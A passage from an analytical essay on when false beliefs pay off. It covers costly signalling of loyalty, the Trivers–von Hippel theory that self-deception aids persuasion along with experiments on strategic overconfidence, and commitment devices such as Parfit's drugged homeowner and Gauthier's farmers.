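1. The expert stays out only when the project is unsound. So by joining she has a 3/4 chance of gaining 1 and a 1/4 chance of losing 5. On average she loses 0.5, and she should stay out.
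2. Suppose she knows that the project is sound with probability 3/4 and that the expert joins with probability 3/4, but forgets that these go together. She then thinks that if he is out, she will lose 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 5, or 2, on average. Joining seems to be worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2, or 0.25, so she joins.

She may know exactly when the expert joins, and would say so if asked, but she doesn't use that knowledge when she decides what to do.

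The winner's curse costs bidders money, and very experienced bidders eventually learn to avoid it. An error that makes money might last longer. Such an error does not have to come from a false belief, because other people respond to what someone will do. The house seller, for instance, might know that she borrowed 250 and has repaid 50, yet still compare every offer with 250. A buyer who knew about this habit would have to offer her 250, just as if she had forgotten the repayments.

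## Beliefs as costly signals of loyalty

The house seller's mistake about her debt raised her price because it changed which offers she would accept. People also respond to what a belief reveals about the person who holds it. A sect may put more trust in a woman who believes its founder never slept than in a doubter, even if the belief makes her no better at anything the sect needs. This reasoning comes from an economist's explanation of why employers value education.

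### Signals that only some people can afford

A *costly signal* is an act or trait that reveals what type someone is because other types would find it too costly. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagines an employer who can't tell good workers from weak ones when hiring. A good worker is worth 2 to the employer and a weak one is worth 1. Education makes neither more productive, but weak workers find it harder, so each unit costs them 1 in money and effort, compared with 1/2 for good workers.

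Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else.

1. A weak worker gets 1 if he doesn't study and 2 − y if he does. He won't study if y is more than 1.
2. A good worker gets 1 if she doesn't study and 2 − y/2 if she does. She will study if y is less than 2.
3. If y is between 1 and 2, only good workers study. The employer then finds that his educated workers really are worth 2, so he has no reason to change his policy.

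In general, a signal separates two types when its reward is greater than its cost to one type and less than its cost to the other.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the workers equally well, and raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 only makes good workers spend more. Spence points out that women might have to study longer than equally able men for the same wage because employers had come to expect it. The signal can also leave everyone worse off. If the requirement is 1.5, a good worker ends up with 1.25 after paying for education. If half the workers are good, an employer who ignored education would pay everyone the average of 1.5. Good workers can gain from the signal only if they are a minority. If a quarter are good, the average wage is 1.25, and a requirement of 1.1 leaves a good worker with 1.45.

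Biologists have a similar theory, though they still dispute it. Zahavi's (1975) *Mate Selection* suggested that animals may prefer mates with traits that make survival harder, because such a handicap tests a mate's quality. Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling* explains that a peacock's tail is heavy and easy for predators to spot, so a bird that survives with a large one is probably strong. The peacock doesn't know he is signalling, and Spence says a student needn't think of his education as a signal either.

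Brusse, Handfield and Zollman (2022), in *Explaining costly religious practices*, point out that a signal can work even if it costs everyone the same, because people may differ in what they stand to gain from sending it. Suppose a painful initiation costs anybody 8. Someone who means to stay in the group for life expects membership to be worth 10, while someone who means to exploit it and move on expects only 5. Only the first will accept the initiation. A signal may even cost a loyal member almost nothing. A gang tattoo does no harm to a man who stays in his gang, but it may get him killed if he tries to leave for another gang.

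### What an implausible belief costs

Suppose that being accepted as loyal is worth 10 to any member of the sect. Believing that the founder never slept harms a member in two ways. First, the member loses the respect of outsiders. This matters less to a loyal member, who spends nearly all her time in the sect, than to a disloyal one, who hopes to find customers or a wife elsewhere. Second, the belief leads to some bad decisions, such as trying to do without sleep.

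| | Loyal member | Disloyal member |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of outsiders' respect | 4 | 12 |
| Bad decisions | 2 | 2 |
| Total cost of the belief | 6 | 14 |
| Net gain if acceptance is worth 10 | 4 | −4 |

Only loyal members gain more than they lose by holding the belief, so the sect can safely trust anyone who holds it. But if half the members are loyal, giving everybody the average reward of 5 would leave even the loyal ones better off than they are with the belief.

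A loyal member can't bring this about on her own. As long as the sect treats doubters as disloyal and gives them nothing, she would lose 4 by giving up the belief. If the sect gave every doubter 5 instead, no loyal member would adopt the belief, because the 5 it added to her reward would be less than the 6 she lost by holding it. Either arrangement can therefore last once it exists. But if fewer than 40% of members are loyal, the average reward is below 4, and loyal members gain from being able to show their loyalty.

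Strict groups may gain more from these burdens than they do in the example. The economist Laurence Iannaccone, in his work on "sacrifice and stigma" in religious groups, argued that odd rules keep out people who would enjoy the benefits of membership without contributing. The rules also make life outside less attractive to members, who then put more into the group. Suppose this raised the value of acceptance from 10 to 13. A loyal member would end up with 7, which is more than the 5 she would get if nobody signalled, and a disloyal one would still lose more by holding the belief than she gained from acceptance. At 15, some disloyal members would gain by adopting the belief too, so a group that offers more has to demand more to keep them out.

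### Why absurd beliefs might work best

A sensible belief is weak evidence of loyalty. Joshi's *Socially Motivated Belief and Its Epistemic Discontents* gives the example of the belief that chairs are for sitting on, which people on every side hold. Suppose instead that half the people the sect meets are loyal to it, and that 60% of the loyal people and 3% of the others believe that the founder never slept. About 95% of the believers are then loyal. But this can't last if the belief is merely rare, because once the sect rewards believers, disloyal people have a reason to adopt the belief. The belief must also have serious drawbacks for disloyal people.

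Holding a belief can be a costly signal of loyalty when it earns the contempt of outsiders. In *Signalling, commitment, and strategic absurdities*, the philosopher Daniel Williams proposes that groups often embrace beliefs that outsiders find absurd as a way of signalling commitment. His *Socially adaptive belief* argues more broadly that we form some beliefs partly because we unconsciously expect other people to react well to them. He sees this as a response to social incentives, since people often reward those around them for holding ungrounded beliefs and punish them for holding reasonable ones.

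The philosopher Eric Funkhouser also thinks people use beliefs to signal. On his website for a planned book, *The Signaling Mind*, he calls some beliefs "both genuine beliefs and literal signals". Funkhouser (2021), in *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling*, says a belief is a signal if evolution, culture or a person's own learning has shaped it to give others information that changes what they do. Few beliefs qualify. For example, others learn little about a man's loyalties from his opinion of the best route home. People can signal by displaying a belief they already have, exaggerating it, or adopting a new one. The audience doesn't have to come to share the belief. A sect member who hears another's confession of faith learns something about her, even if he privately doubts the founder.

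The legal scholar Dan Kahan calls people's tendency to weigh evidence in ways that protect their standing in a group they identify with *identity-protective cognition*. Joshi reports that Kahan and colleagues found in 2017 that even mathematically skilled people tended to make basic statistical errors when the resulting conclusion suited their side. Joshi thinks such errors persist because they do the individual so little harm. Someone who misjudges a house she is buying bears the whole loss. If she is wrong about climate change, her opinion has almost no effect on policy and she bears only a tiny share of the harm from a bad policy, but she may lose friends by disagreeing with them.

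This evidence shows that loyalties distort people's reasoning, but not that people hold their beliefs in order to signal. They may just trust their own side. The philosopher Neil Levy, whose view Joshi discusses, argues that it is often rational to believe what one's community believes, because other people's agreement is evidence. If every adult a girl knows has told her that the founder never slept, she may believe it on the best evidence she has. Her belief shows that she grew up in the sect, but it doesn't show how much she would give up for it.

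Joshi replies that agreement within a community is poor evidence if the community punishes people who disagree. He gives the example of drawing ten marbles from the top of an urn and finding that eight are blue. This suggests that most of the marbles in the urn are blue, until one learns that somebody weighted the red ones with iron and shook the urn so that they sank. Similarly, a woman who knows that the sect expels doubters should give less weight to never having met one.

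### What the communes demanded

Researchers have tested costly signalling on communes, whose members have to share the work and may be tempted to leave it to others. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) used historical records of 83 American communes from the 19th century to test whether those that imposed more restrictions and rituals on their members lasted longer. They found this tendency among religious communes but not among secular ones.

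The secular communes are a problem for the theory, because a rule that demands sacrifice should drive away uncommitted people whatever its purpose. Patheos' *Why religious communes succeed and secular ones fail* (2009) suggests that secular members have to get their rewards in this life, from things like the company of people they can trust, and that these may not be worth the sacrifice. Religious members may also expect a reward from their god. If so, a fast separates believers from doubters because only the believers think it will get them into heaven. Giving up meat in a secular commune separates people only if the committed members expect to gain more by staying than the uncommitted ones do.

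A comparison of historical communes can't establish what made some of them last. Those that survived longer had more time to add rules and leave records of them, and founders who could enforce strict rules may have been better leaders in other ways. Survival is only one measure of success, since some people joined communes for reasons unrelated to how long they would last. Rules about fasting or dress also concern what members do, so the study provides better evidence for costly practices than for costly beliefs.

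A signal also has to impress the people who see it. *Discerning devotion*, which draws on 20 months of fieldwork in two villages in South India, points out that most tests examine only whether people who perform costly religious acts really are more helpful. *Costly signaling increases trust, even across religious affiliations* (2015) tested observers instead and found that people trusted someone more if he had borne a cost for his religion, whether he was Christian or Muslim. If the costs revealed only loyalty to one's own group, they shouldn't have made people trust members of another religion, so observers may take them as a sign of good character in general.

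The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers a different explanation of costly rituals, which Brusse and colleagues compare with signalling. Someone who says that blue mushrooms are safe and then eats one is more convincing than someone who only says so. In the same way, people who see worshippers give away money may conclude that the worshippers really believe in their god, and come to believe in him too. In the signalling account, observers reward the worshipper rather than copy her. Brusse and colleagues mention a field study in Indonesia by Manvir Singh and Henrich that looked at how people see religious leaders who keep strict rules, and found support for both explanations. The communes' rituals may therefore have helped both by keeping members convinced and by driving away the uncommitted.

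### Why saying the creed might be enough

Even if costly signals of loyalty work, there is an objection to the idea that anyone needs a false belief to send one:

1. The sect can reward its members only for what it observes.
2. It observes what they say and do, but not what they believe.
3. A member can say and do what a believer would without being one.
4. So she can earn the same reward without the belief, and avoid the bad decisions that the belief would cause.

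The costs in the table strengthen the objection. If a loyal member claims to believe that the founder never slept without believing it, she loses 4 in outsiders' respect but sleeps as usual, so she ends up with 6 instead of 4. A disloyal member would lose 12 by making the same claim, so he still won't make it. The two members differ only in how much they mind outsiders' contempt, and outsiders will despise anyone who seems to believe the claim.

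It isn't obvious that the sect should care whether she is sincere. It wants loyal members, and a woman who makes herself ridiculous by repeating something she doubts has given good evidence of her loyalty. *The origin and function of arbitrary signals* similarly uses an economic model to explain false statements about public controversies. In its account, people make these statements to win the approval of their own side, and the statements need have nothing to do with the controversy except that others treat them as signals. Brusse and colleagues say that a church collection could still identify committed members even if nobody in the congregation believed in God. In *Showing our seams*, his reply to Funkhouser, Levy argues that states of mind short of full belief can also serve as signals.

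Joshi, drawing on Funkhouser, replies that pretending has its own drawbacks. The pretender's face or voice may give her away. She has to watch who is listening and keep two stories straight, and if she thinks of herself as honest, she may find the pretence uncomfortable. If another member asks what the founder did all night, a believer can say whatever seems likely to her, while a pretender has to work out what a believer would say.

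Suppose the effort of pretending lowers a loyal member's payoff by 1, and the sect catches her with probability q and gives her nothing if it does. Her average payoff is then 10(1 − q) − 4 − 1, or 5 − 10q. A sincere believer gets 4, so sincerity is better if q is above 10%. If the sect also imposes a punishment that lowers the payoff of anyone it catches by 20, sincerity is better once q is above about 3%.

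These figures depend on the belief being fairly harmless. If it led to decisions that cost her 4 instead of 2, she would do better to pretend unless the sect caught her more than 30% of the time. People therefore have most reason to be sincere when a false belief harms them least. Many political opinions do their holders little harm. If being wrong about the causes of crime has almost no effect on someone, she may as well believe what her friends believe and save herself the trouble of pretending. Scepticism about Covid may be far more harmful. Cardiff University's *Thoughts for Sale* notes that it may help a sceptic among people who share it but harms her if it leads her to refuse a vaccine.

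Funkhouser accepts that pretence is often the better choice. He asks why a person would believe something when he could lie or wear a red hat to show his political allegiance. He answers that people will probably use beliefs as signals only where they have no easier, cheaper or more credible way to send the same message. Anyone can put on a hat or assert something, he says, so a belief is the more reliable signal only if other people check whether it is genuine.

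A group can test whether someone is sincere by seeing whether she acts on what she says, but if it can see how its members act, it has less need to know what they believe. Suppose a sect forbids blood transfusions and its members sit with one another in hospital. A pretender must refuse the transfusion or expose herself, so she runs the same medical risk as a believer, though a believer may find it easier to bear. The group learns as much from the pretender's refusal as from a believer's. If nobody from the sect is there, the pretender can accept the blood and say nothing, while the believer still refuses it and is worse off for being sincere.

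Sincerity matters more if outsiders never hear the creed. A disloyal member could then recite it at secret meetings and laugh about it at work without losing anybody's respect. The sect would have to question him closely to find out whether he meant it, though he might not be able to keep pretending in a village where people live and work together for years. But the sect could also make each member recite the creed in the market square, in front of his customers, so that a disloyal member would have as much to lose as a sincere one.

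Real belief is hardest to replace with professed belief when a group needs people to behave well unobserved. A treasurer who is often alone with the sect's money has a reason not to steal if she believes that God sees and punishes thieves, but saying so without believing it doesn't give her that reason. Here the sect wants the belief for its effect on her conduct, so the belief has to bear on theft. She could sincerely believe that the founder never slept and still take the money.

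## Deceiving oneself in order to persuade others

The sect member who only pretended to believe had to control her expression and keep track of two stories. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers thought difficulties like hers might explain why people deceive themselves. In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, he suggested that we do it to deceive others better. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* contrasts this with the traditional view among psychologists, that we overrate ourselves because it feels good. But feeling good doesn't by itself help anyone survive or have children, so it poorly explains why the habit would have evolved.

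### The case for sincere error

Trivers later developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel. The argument of von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, has four steps:

1. People who knowingly deceive others may give themselves away, partly because it takes effort to keep both the truth and the lie in mind.
2. Someone who believes what she says has only one story to remember and no intention to hide, so she doesn't show these signs.
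3. Liars suffer when others catch them, and people are likely to be more lenient towards someone who was sincerely mistaken.
4. A tendency to believe convenient falsehoods can therefore benefit people, provided that it gains them more than the false beliefs cost.

Von Hippel and Trivers add that people can benefit from overrating themselves even when they have no particular lie to tell, because they will show more confidence than they have reason to feel.

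In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, Trivers describes self-deception as "the active misrepresentation of reality to the conscious mind". This makes it sound as if one part of the mind knows the truth and hides it from another. Von Hippel and Trivers think this can happen, because a person's unconscious memories and attitudes may differ from her conscious ones. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier told Scientific American that he finds the whole concept misleading, since no part of us sets out to fool another. We can avoid this dispute by defining *self-deception* more broadly, as coming to hold a belief against one's evidence because one is motivated to hold it. Someone can do this without having known the truth, for instance by accepting compliments more readily than criticism.

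We can write the fourth step as a condition. Suppose a speaker gains S if she convinces a listener of something false. Her chance of convincing him is b if she believes it and l if she is lying. If she believes it, she also loses C by acting on it in the rest of her life. She does better to believe it than to lie if (b − l)S > C.

### How well people spot lies

The difference between b and l may be small, because people are bad at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled many experiments in which people judged whether someone was lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies.

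These figures give a rough idea of what sincerity is worth to the dealer with the failing gearbox, who gets an extra 2,000 if her customer thinks she trusts the car. Suppose the customer is no better at spotting lies than Bond and DePaulo's judges, and that they would have believed a self-deceived dealer as often as an honest person. Her chance of convincing him is then 0.61 if she believes in the car and 0.53 if she doesn't, so believing in it gains her 0.08 × 2,000, or 160, on average. If the belief also leads her into decisions that cost her 600, and she cares only about money, she should lie instead.

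Punishment can reverse this result. Suppose that a customer who pays the higher price always finds the fault later, and then does the dealer 1,500 of harm if he thinks she lied but only 500 if he thinks she made an honest mistake. Net of this harm, a lying dealer gains 0.53 × 500, or 265, on average, and a sincere one gains 0.61 × 1,500, or 915. Sincerity is now worth 650, more than the 600 it costs her. But this works only if the customer can tell afterwards that she was sincere. If he assumes that any dealer must have known, he will do her 1,500 of harm either way, and sincerity gains her only 40.

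Bond and DePaulo's figures may understate how often liars fail in ordinary life. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) point out in *Deception and Self-Deception* that outside the laboratory people try to deceive spouses, professional recruiters and loan officers, who may be harder to fool. But some listeners can check the facts, and then the speaker's sincerity doesn't help. A customer who has a mechanic inspect the car will find out about the gearbox whatever the dealer believes.

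### Beliefs that shift before an argument

The theory requires that the prospect of persuading someone biases people's beliefs, that the biased beliefs make them more persuasive, and that they end up better off as a result. An experiment can confirm one of these claims without confirming the others, and the evidence is strongest for the first.

Schwardmann and van der Weele gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and divided them into groups of four. They told half of them that they could earn €15 later by convincing interviewers that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, under a payment rule that made honest estimates the most profitable. Those told about the interviews put the chance at 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% for the rest.

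The result was fragile. One person in the comparison group gave an estimate of 5%, and without that estimate the difference is no longer statistically significant at the usual level. But when Schwardmann and van der Weele repeated the experiment with 400 people, they found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

Half the people in each group were in its top two, so accurate estimates would have averaged 50%. Even the participants with nobody to persuade were overconfident, by 7.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 4.4 in the second. The prospect of an interview can't explain this. They may have enjoyed thinking well of themselves, or they may have brought a habit that helps them persuade people elsewhere. In the second experiment, Schwardmann and van der Weele also looked for other reasons why the interview might raise confidence, such as a wish to feel less guilty about lying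 or to seem consistent to the experimenter, but found no evidence for them.

Beliefs about one's own intelligence are a special case, because most people like to think they are clever. Debating competitions allow a cleaner test, because organisers randomly assign each debater a side. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The debaters learned their topic and side, and had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, they answered questions about relevant facts, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize. For a debate about free movement in the European Union, for example, they estimated the chance that more than 35% of British survey respondents thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for Britain.

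The two sides already disagreed about the facts before the debate. Debaters gave a probability about 7 percentage points higher, on average, to a statement that favoured a proposal if they had to defend the proposal than if they had to attack it. They also became more confident that their side would win the same debate in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference, with a gap of about 6 points. Their side had no clear effect on their donations to charities connected with the topic before the debate.

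The debaters knew that their sides had been assigned at random, so the assignment gave them no evidence about who was right. They were not beginners, and the more experienced among them were about half as biased about the facts but just as biased about the strength of their side. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 didn't clearly reduce either bias.

### How people come to believe their own case

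People can reach a convenient belief by ceasing to look for information while what they have seen still supports it. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) studied this in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*. According to Scientific American, they offered 306 people online a bonus for writing a persuasive speech about a man called Mark. They told some to make him seem likable, some to make him seem unlikable, and the rest to give their honest impression. The participants first watched short videos of Mark, and could stop at any break. For some of them, the videos began with good behaviour, such as returning a wallet, and ended with bad behaviour, such as punching a friend. Others saw the bad behaviour first.

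People who had to praise Mark stopped sooner if the good videos came first, and they came to like him more. Those who had to criticise him stopped sooner if the bad videos came first, and they came to like him less. Both groups may still have believed only what their evidence supported. Someone who has seen Mark return a wallet and hasn't seen him punch anyone has some reason to like him. Like the dealer who never had her gearbox examined, she has avoided evidence instead of ignoring it. She may also have stopped just because she had enough material for her speech.

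In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) recruited 600 people online to take a 30-question general-knowledge test. Half then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their own scores. The other half estimated their scores first. In one version, participants could choose 10 of their answers to check before starting either task. Among those about to write an essay, 80% of the answers they chose were correct, compared with 67% among those about to estimate their scores.

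The essay writers' choices were representative, because they had answered about 80% of the whole test correctly, so the result doesn't show that they were looking for good news. They differed from the people who were trying to be accurate because that group checked its more doubtful answers, which is sensible, since checking an answer one is sure of teaches one little. When Soldà and colleagues repeated this version with 100 students in a laboratory, the essay writers did favour easy questions. The answers they checked were right 12 percentage points more often than their answers as a whole.

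Even then, choosing easy questions should not make a careful thinker more confident. If she remembers that she chose questions she found easy, she will expect to get most of them right, and will learn little about the other questions from doing so. To become overconfident, she has to forget or ignore how she chose the questions. The debaters seem to have made a similar mistake. On average, they thought of nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other, and those who thought of more arguments for their side tended to be more convinced by it. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the bias about facts and 44% of the bias about which side was stronger.

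Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber propose that human reasoning evolved to produce arguments for persuading others. If so, self-persuasion might be only a by-product of preparing an argument, with no benefit of its own. Schwardmann and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish this theory from von Hippel and Trivers's.

In Soldà and colleagues' online experiment, people who wrote their essays before estimating their scores gave estimates 0.65 of a question higher than the others did, although they had done no better. Both groups underestimated their scores, but those who wrote first were closer on average, at 0.6 of a question too low compared with 1.4 for the others. Both groups overrated themselves relative to other people, and those who wrote first did so more. Because they gave their estimates after writing, the writing itself may have changed their minds,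 as well as the prospect of it.

Schwardmann and colleagues put several such results on a common scale by dividing each difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary. The motorcycle case, in which people bargained over a lawsuit, also appears here because the participants argued for a side.

| Experiment | Belief that differed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
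| Motorcycle case, 1995 | What the judge awarded | 0.93 |
| Motorcycle case, 2019 replication | What the judge awarded | 0.39 |
| Schwardmann and van der Weele, both experiments | Own chance of being in the top two | 0.31 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues, debaters | Facts relevant to the debate | 0.26 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues, debaters | Strength of own side | 0.23 |
| Soldà and colleagues, online | Own test score | 0.11 |

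The average effect across seven laboratory studies was 0.87. The debaters' average effect, including donations, was about a fifth of that. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may be more willing to publish large effects, and that laboratory researchers may choose topics on which people are easily biased. So the effect is probably real but smaller than it appeared in the early experiments.

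### Whether belief persuades

To test whether confidence persuades, one has to change people's confidence without changing their ability. Schwardmann and van der Weele did this in the second part of their Munich experiment by showing a coloured ball to each person about to be interviewed. If she was in the top two of her group, the ball had a 75% chance of being black and a 25% chance of being red. Otherwise, the chances were reversed. Luck therefore made some people more confident than others who had done equally well.

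Each person then faced four interviewers and told each one, in a single sentence, the probability that she was in the top two. The interviewers couldn't ask questions, but they had a few seconds to study her face and posture, and they earned money by judging her correctly. The main analysis covers 96 people. Among those who had done equally well, interviewers rated the ones who had seen a black ball 5.7 percentage points higher on average, though the data are compatible with anything from about 1 to 10 points. The researchers estimate that each extra point of private confidence raised an interviewer's rating by about a third of a point.

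This is good evidence that private confidence persuades, but the people who saw a misleading black ball hadn't deceived themselves. The ball was evidence, so they were right to become more confident. The prospect of an interview had raised people's confidence by 4.2 points in one experiment and 6.4 in the other. If self-deceived confidence persuades equally well, this experiment implies that such increases would raise their ratings by roughly 1 to 2 points.

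Contestants might have gained as much by lying as by deceiving themselves. At any given level of private confidence, those who claimed a probability one point higher got ratings about 0.28 of a point higher. If the claim itself caused the difference, a contestant could have gained about 1.4 points by claiming a probability 5 points higher than she believed. Schwardmann and van der Weele conclude that words and manner mattered about equally.

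According to the theory, sincerity should matter more when listeners are better at detecting lies. To test this, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave some interviewers a three-minute lesson on signs of lying, such as fidgeting and fast breathing. By chance, very few of the people these interviewers met had seen a misleading ball, so the results are hard to interpret. Taken at face value, they go against the theory, because the trained interviewers recognised real ability and paid no attention to private confidence.

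In Soldà and colleagues' experiment, reviewers read essays online without seeing or hearing the writers. They guessed that people who had written their essays before estimating their own scores had answered 22.4 questions correctly, compared with 21.8 for those who had estimated their scores first. Soldà and colleagues attribute the difference to confidence, which requires assuming that the order of the tasks affected the essays in no other way. But someone who has just written down a modest estimate of her score may feel awkward about boasting in her essay, however confident she is. In the abstract of the published version, Soldà and colleagues call the evidence that confidence persuaded the reviewers only "suggestive".

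Smith and colleagues paid people to present a particular view of a man called Mark, and found that those who had come to believe it wrote more persuasively. But the participants got both their opinions and their material from the same videos, so it is hard to tell whether they were more persuasive because they believed what they wrote or because they had better stories to tell.

Some debaters already held beliefs that suited the side they later drew. Judges gave them slightly higher scores, but the difference could be due to chance. These debaters didn't have to persuade themselves of anything, so even a clear result would have shown only that it helps to agree with one's own speech.

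### Status and exposure

Confidence may also improve a person's standing over months or years. According to Scientific American, the psychologist Cameron Anderson showed in 2012 that overconfident people seem more competent to others and have higher social status. Von Hippel and his colleagues followed 894 Australian schoolboys for two years to compare several possible benefits of overconfidence. Boys who overrated their sporting ability or their intelligence didn't later have better mental health or perform better. Of these two groups, only the boys who overrated their sporting ability became more popular. The researchers suggest that the schoolboys may have cared more about sport than about intelligence. But the boys' confidence wasn't randomly assigned, so something else, such as an outgoing personality, might have made them both overconfident and popular.

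People who gain status in this way may keep it even after others learn that it was undeserved. *When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others* (Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, 2013) found that groups did little to punish overconfident members after learning how well they had really done. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney et al., 2019) found that the penalty depended on how people had expressed their confidence. Observers at first preferred overconfident people to cautious ones. After seeing the results, they still preferred those who had shown their confidence only in their manner, but they now thought less of those who had put it into words than of the cautious people. Others can check a claim to be 95% sure against the result, whereas someone who merely looked sure can deny having claimed anything.

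This gives the theory some support, since self-deception is supposed to make people seem confident. It also suggests a limit, because a salesman who sincerely believes in a bad product will probably tell his customers that it is good, and they will remember what he said.

Listeners who expect overconfidence can also allow for it. At two of the debating tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues asked the judges to predict the debaters' answers. The judges expected the two sides to differ by about 10 percentage points on the facts, and the real difference was about 8. If listeners know that speakers are overconfident by 6 points on average, they can subtract 6 from each speaker's apparent confidence. Speakers then gain nothing on average, but someone with accurate beliefs does worse than before, because listeners subtract 6 from her confidence too. She would have to become as overconfident as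 everyone else just to be judged correctly. The error can therefore persist after it has stopped benefiting anyone, as with the optimistic litigants who all settled at 50.

The Munich interviews would have had the same result even if the interviewers had suspected nothing. Each interviewer met four people and rated how likely each was to be in the top two, so the four ratings had to add up to 200%. One person could raise her rating only by lowering the others'. If all four had become equally overconfident, their ratings would have stayed the same.

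### What the error costs

Few of these experiments measured what the false beliefs cost. The debating study did, because the debaters could win money for accurate answers. Their chance of winning the prize was about 65.5%, compared with 69.3% for judges who answered the same questions and had no side to defend. Assuming that the judges didn't know more, the debaters' bias cost them about 19 cents when the prize was €5 and €2 when it was €50. These are small sums, but the benefit to the debaters was too small to detect with confidence.

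A belief adopted for the sake of a speech would do less harm if the speaker could drop it afterwards. But after an hour of hearing each other's arguments, debaters on opposing sides still differed about the facts by 5 percentage points. At the online tournaments, most of the difference remained the next day, though the debaters had taken part in at least one unrelated debate since. Somebody who persuades people for a living might never drop such beliefs.

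Schwardmann and van der Weele expect overconfidence to be most common where competition is fierce, real ability is hard to measure and success depends on persuasion. They mention job interviews and self-employed people who need to persuade investors. Mercier doubts that overconfidence helps even there, because he thinks it may backfire in the long run.

Some evidence from the finance industry suggests that people can lose money by believing their own sales pitch. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a study that found financial advisers put their own savings into the underperforming funds they earned commissions for selling. Another study found that people who worked in mortgage providers' sales departments before the 2008 crash did worse with their own property investments than people outside the business. Schwardmann and colleagues think self-persuasion may explain both findings, though they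 call this speculative. An adviser might instead have chosen to sell those funds because she already believed in them. Her losses also don't prove that she would have been better off without the belief. To know that, one would have to weigh them against the extra commission she earned by being sincere, compared with a colleague who sold the same funds but kept his own money elsewhere.

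## Whether a commitment or a different desire would do as well

The adviser who sold poor funds but kept his own savings elsewhere could earn his commission without believing his sales pitch. To show that someone needs a false belief, one has to rule out alternatives like his. The argument has four premises:

1. Other people respond to what she believes.
2. She can't hide what she really believes.
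3. No commitment or desire would make them respond in the same way.
4. The false belief does her little damage elsewhere.

The first premise already rules out the case where the customer's mechanic inspects the gearbox and the case where the blackmailer threatens everyone, because neither the mechanic nor the blackmailer responds to what the other person believes.

Hiding a belief is often easier than it seems, even from a machine. Wapner (2024) cites estimates that lie detectors are right about 70% to 80% of the time. Suppose a blackmailer tests a woman with one that is right 75% of the time. If she only pretends to believe that her letters are harmless, it catches her 75% of the time and she pays 40, for an average loss of 30. If she sincerely believes it, the detector misreads her 25% of the time and she loses 100, for an average loss of 25. The false belief saves her only 5, which is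 less than the 15 it costs her if it makes her leave the letters in an unlocked drawer. With a detector that is right 80% of the time, it would save her 12, still less than 15. At 70%, she does better to pretend even if the drawer is locked.

In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagines a nation whose only reliable protection against a nuclear attack is the threat to retaliate. The nation fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff, so it can count on the threat only if it really intends to carry it out. Spies would be looking for that intention, which the nation's leaders could have while knowing exactly what a nuclear war would do.

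Derek Parfit (1984) makes a similar point about promises in *Reasons and Persons*. Someone who can deceive others may do best to seem trustworthy and break her promises whenever she can do so secretly. But if everyone can see through her, they will exclude her from useful agreements unless she really is disposed to keep her word, even when she believes, perhaps correctly, that keeping it will be worse for her.

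### Schelling's answer to armed robbery

In an example from Parfit, a man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who can't arrive for at least fifteen minutes. The robber says that unless the owner opens his safe within five minutes, he will start shooting the owner's children, one by one. Handing over the gold inside is dangerous because the robber may then kill the whole family to stop them from describing his car. Refusing is also dangerous because he may shoot one child to prove that he is serious.

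The owner swallows a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He reels about the room, telling the robber that he wants his children killed because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he cries out that it is agony and begs the robber to continue. Threats no longer work on him, and he seems unlikely to note down the robber's number plate, so the robber can only flee.

The drug breaks the connection between what the owner wants and what he does, and it can do this without giving him any false beliefs. He says that he loves his children and that the torture hurts, and he is right about both.

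Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. The philosopher David Gauthier objected that the crazy acts are themselves rational, because they convince the robber that threats are useless. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit therefore changes the example so that the robber sees the owner take the drug and knows what it does. The owner wants to preserve his manuscripts, so he now gains nothing by burning them, but in his drugged state he burns them anyway. He benefits from that state, and his acts are an unwelcome side effect.

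A person can also become hard to threaten without becoming irrational. Schelling had heard that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate values that protect them from discipline. A patient's threat to cut a vein in his arm unless he gets his way can work even if he knows what the cut would do to him, as long as he minds it less than the staff do.

### When a threat fails

Gauthier once argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy of deterrence, it is also rational to retaliate when deterrence fails. He withdrew this claim in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he argues that someone should carry out a costly intention only if she will still be better off than if she had never formed it.

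Gauthier's first example is about two farmers. To put numbers on it, suppose one farmer would gain 10 from help with his harvest and lose 4 by returning it later. He is about to retire to Florida, so he won't need his neighbour's goodwill. The neighbour can tell whether his promise to return the help is sincere, and will help only if it is. Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer would gain by breaking the promise. But if he keeps it, he is still 6 better off than if he had never made it. Gauthier concludes that keeping it is rational, and that the farmer can therefore make it sincerely.

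Now suppose the neighbour stops helping to maintain a lane they share. The farmer would be 4 worse off if he maintained it alone and 10 worse off if he lost it. He threatens to let it fall into ruin unless the neighbour helps. If the neighbour ignores the threat and the farmer carries it out, the farmer will be 6 worse off than if he had never made it. So he should maintain the lane, and if he knows this in advance, he can't sincerely make the threat.

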